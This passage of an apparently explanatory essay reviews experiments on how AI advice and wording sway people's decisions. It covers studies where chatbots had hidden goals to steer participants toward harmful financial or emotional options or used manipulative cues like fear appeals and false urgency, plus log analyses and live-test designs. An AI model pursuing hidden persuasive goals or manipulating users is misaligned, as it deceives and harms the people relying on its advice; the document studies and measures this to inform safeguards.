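| Assumption | Average shift after five replies |
|---|---|
| Only the last reply matters | 0.9 points |
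| The first exposure has the full effect and later ones add nothing | 3.3 points |
| Every exposure adds 6 points | 4.5 points |

A trial that shows each person one piece of advice can't tell these cases apart.

Personalization can make users' exposure to the trigger depend on how easily it sways them. Suppose the trigger moves half of users by 12 points and the other half not at all, so the average effect is still 6 points. If the AI uses the trigger in 25% of its replies to the first group and 5% of its replies to the second, the overall frequency is still 15%, but the average shift is 0.5 × 0.25 × 12 = 1.5 points. With the frequencies reversed, it is 0.3 points. User selection can have the same effect without personalization, for example if people who trust AI ask it for advice more often and are also easier to sway.

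It is unclear how much tailoring helps current systems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. Giving the models information about the person increased the change in opinion by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, however, tying arguments to investors' lives had a large effect on how they ranked stocks.

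Repeated use could make the shift larger or smaller. In one of the political experiments, 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later, so the effects of frequent conversations could build up. But regular users may learn from experience that an AI's confident tone or preselected options carry little information.

A trigger usually has less effect when users check the advice. If a third of users look up the funds' fees and then ignore the preselection, the average shift falls from 0.9 points to 0.6. However, the trigger can also affect how many people check. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people searched the internet more often when an answer began with a hedge, so a researcher can't assume that checking reduces every trigger's effect by the same fraction.

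### Counting manipulative cues

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured frequency and effect separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants stated a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or turned over cards with written arguments. Both the chatbot and the cards favoured one side.

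The chatbot always had a hidden goal of persuading the participant. For one group, the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. For another, they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A second language model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies with the instructions to manipulate and 8.8% without them. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an ordinary assistant would use these cues, because an ordinary assistant has no such hidden goal.

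The difference in cue frequency had no clear effect on policy views. Both chatbots changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but the two chatbots did not differ significantly. One reason may be that the frequencies are per reply, and the gap may be smaller over a whole conversation. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues occurred independently, 84% of five-reply conversations would contain a cue with the instruction and 37% without it. That is a ratio of about 2.3, compared with 3.4 per reply (30.3% to 8.8%).

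The instruction to manipulate did affect some other outcomes, making participants more likely to strengthen their existing view about investments and to switch sides about supplements. Without the instruction, the chatbot was less likely than the cards to strengthen participants' views about supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards may have been unusually persuasive in that study because they presented the arguments as reviews from a focus group.

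These comparisons aren't information-matched. The chatbot wrote its own replies, so the facts could differ between conversations, while the cards contained fixed arguments. The rule against deception applied to only one chatbot group, so the groups may have differed in how much false information they received as well as in tactics.

The studies also report correlations between individual cues and outcomes. Participants were less likely to move toward the chatbot's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. The chatbot may have used these appeals when someone was already resisting, so the correlation doesn't show that they backfire. In a matched follow-up, researchers could rewrite real replies that appeal to fear, keeping the claims but removing the appeal, and show each participant one of the two versions at random.

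Even then, multiplying a frequency from one setting by an effect from another would be risky, because outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The policy studies also stopped participants from leaving the browser window, because some of the organizations they read about were fictitious. The results therefore don't include any protection people get from looking things up.

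### Hidden goals and real money

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a smaller trial with 233 participants. They considered hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The control group received advice from a neutral AI that tried to help. A second AI had a hidden goal of steering people toward a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a set of established psychological strategies. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

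| Problem | Neutral AI | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures.)

The gap of about 30 points between the neutral AI and the others comes mostly from what the AI recommended. The last two columns are better for studying delivery, since both AIs had hidden goals. Adding strategies made almost no difference, but with about 38 people per group making three decisions each, the margin of error for the financial problems is at least 13 points either way. The strategies may also have put some people off. In the financial problems, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the AI had strategies, versus 13.2% when it had only the goal.

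Participants in that trial had nothing at stake. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants decided how much real money to give, and neither AI nor human advice significantly changed the amount. But the AI had no instructions to push for any particular amount, and its suggestions averaged £36.7, close to the human advisers' average of £35.9.

The experiment also doesn't establish that AI advice has no effect on donations. People who talked to the AI gave £4.6 less on average than people with no adviser, with a 95% confidence interval from about £10.3 less to £1.1 more. AI advice could therefore have cut donations by as much as a third. A Bayesian analysis found the data only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as if it had one, which is weak evidence. Participants rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers,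 so opinions of an adviser are again a poor guide to its influence.

Other experiments show that an AI with a persuasive goal can change decisions about real money. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, paid participants according to their choice between two index fund providers. For the amount each person had decided to invest, one provider was better however the market moved, but this was hard to see from the fees. A chatbot that promoted the better provider increased the share choosing it by 23.6 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse provider reduced that share by 29.3 points. Telling participants that the chatbot was the tool of a bank with an interest in their choice made no detectable difference.

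The second effect counts as an increase in mistakes because the right answer is known. The two recommendations had different content, so the study doesn't show how much of either effect came from wording.

### Whether matching removes the main channel of influence

Facts may persuade people more than the triggers that matched trials usually vary. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models moved opinions by 10.60 points when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 8.34 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values was less effective than the basic instruction. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

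At that rate, an AI that made 15 extra claims would gain 4.5 points. A trial that gives both groups the same claims can't detect such a gain. Even if the trial shows that tone makes no difference, the AI may still influence people greatly through which claims it presents.

The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own training. These figures describe differences between conditions, not the share of an AI's influence caused by information. A model that makes more claims may also write longer messages or sound more expert.

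A later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), directly restricted the AI's output. It compared AI systems with elite debaters who had practised against the AI. The AI was 4.1 points more persuasive when it could write freely. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it take about a minute and a half to reply, as the debaters did. This is better evidence that the AI's advantage depends on volume, but the restriction changed message length, speed and the amount of information at the same time.

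The debaters' own results are inconclusive. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, and their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would have added about half a point, too little for the experiment to detect.

More claims also don't always mean more information. In the 2025 experiments, the instruction to use facts reduced the share of accurate claims by one version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. Readers may also be impressed by the number of arguments without weighing each one. A matched trial can test this by adding claims that follow from those already stated:

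> I'd choose fund A. It charges 0.2% a year, and fund B charges 0.5%.

> I'd choose fund A because it charges 0.2% a year, while fund B charges 0.5%. On $10,000, you'd pay $20 a year with A instead of $50 with B.

An ideal reader who knows that the version was chosen at random learns the same thing from either version. If the second version persuades more people, they may be responding to the number of claims, or the dollar figures may have helped them understand the fees. A comprehension question about the yearly cost would help distinguish between these explanations.

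### How effects shrink outside the laboratory

Published experiments often find larger effects than similar interventions have at scale. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, studied nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, such as a new default or a simpler letter. In trials from academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, run by two large American government nudge units, the average was 1.4 points.

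A preregistered trial whose result is published regardless of the outcome needs a much smaller discount than a typical published trial, so it would be a mistake to divide every laboratory result by six. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Journals tend to publish trials with significant results, and a small trial reaches significance only when its estimate is large. Without that selection, the academic average would be about 3.6 points. Differences in the nudges themselves account for most of the remaining gap.

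People without practical experience also tend to expect too much of an intervention. In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that most forecasters overestimated the effects of the government nudges, while people who worked on nudges predicted those effects almost perfectly.

Another reason for shrinkage is that experiments make people read the material. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared survey experiments with real news on the same subject. In 2007, the trustees of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, warned about its finances. Shortly before the announcement, the researchers gave some survey respondents the main facts, including that Medicare would run out of money before Social Security, the public pension programme. They measured what other respondents knew and believed before and after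 the announcement.

| Change in percentage points | Survey experiment | Everyone, after the news | People whose news source carried the facts, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that Medicare would run out first | +15 | −2 | +13 |
| Believed that Medicare was in crisis | +11 | 0 | +8 |

The announcement had no detectable effect on the public as a whole, probably because many people never came across the facts. The result in the last column is closer to the survey result, but it is based on only 53 people whose source reported the facts, and the change in belief was not significant. In a second survey, the experiment increased knowledge by 22 points, while the news increased it by about 9 points more among graduates than among others. The news figure is a rough estimate because graduates stood in for people likely to have seen the coverage.

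Users of an AI can also skip parts of a reply. If only 40% read the sentence that contains a trigger, the average shift in the pension example falls to 0.15 × 0.4 × 6 = 0.36 points. Skipping matters less for triggers that are hard to miss, such as a preselected option. Wording can still have large effects in real use. Stating the savings amount per day quadrupled sign-ups among new users of a financial app.

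### What conversation logs can show

Logs of real conversations are the most direct evidence of how often AI systems use a bias trigger. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 AI replies together with the user's next message. Among replies containing a claim or recommendation the user could check, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. An appeal to unnamed experts could be a bias trigger, and the 31.9% figure gives a rough idea of how often users encounter one.

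The logs also contain some evidence of checking, with users asking for support or disputing the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. However, asking an AI whether it is sure isn't an independent check, and the logs don't record whether users clicked on links or searched elsewhere. Biswas and Lin label the remaining messages as accepting the answer, which means only that the user continued without visibly questioning it.

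For advice, the most important gap is that the analysis doesn't cover what people do after the conversation. Someone who reads a recommendation to buy a fund, closes the app and buys it sends no further message, so the analysis excludes the AI's reply. The conversations also came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, and those people may not be typical users.

Researchers can't easily estimate a trigger's effect from logs either, because the AI doesn't use triggers at random. Users might question hedged answers more often because of the hedge, or because the AI tends to hedge on difficult questions. Controlling for topic and length only partly solves this problem.

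### Randomizing wording in a live product

A company could estimate the effect by randomizing the wording. Whenever its AI drafted a reply containing the trigger, the company would randomly send the user either that reply or a matched version without the trigger. The test would measure the effect on people asking their own questions, in conversations where the AI uses the trigger. It would also include users who skim the answer or check it.

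Randomizing at that moment requires far fewer participants. Detecting a 6-point effect with 80% power takes about 1,080 people per group, or about 14,400 conversations in total if the trigger appears in 15% of them. Comparing all users of the normal system with all users of a version that never uses the trigger would reduce the average effect to 0.9 points, which takes about 48,400 people per group to detect. However, the company could use the larger design to find out whether the effects of repeated exposure build up or fade, if it kept each user in the same group for several months.

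A model would have to write the matched versions on the spot, so the company would need to check a sample of the pairs for differences in content.

Consent is harder to arrange in real use than in a paid study. People who ask an AI about their pension want help with a decision, and few will have read a clause about experiments in the terms of service. Telling them about the test just before the advice could change the effect of the wording. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed their participants afterwards, but in real use a debriefing may come too late for someone who has already moved their savings.

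As a compromise, a company could ask users in advance whether they will take part in occasional wording tests, without saying when each test happens. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the results would apply less clearly to everyone else. Removing a trigger the system already uses is easier to justify than adding one, though the control group still receives wording that the company suspects is misleading. Independent reviewers could limit such tests to decisions that users can easily reverse.

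Measuring the outcome raises a separate privacy problem. The company would need to know which fund each person bought, perhaps from a bank or a later survey, but permission to vary the wording of advice doesn't include permission to collect that information. Companies may also prefer not to publish evidence that their product sways customers, so outsiders could rely on the results only if the company had publicly registered the test and committed to reporting what it found.
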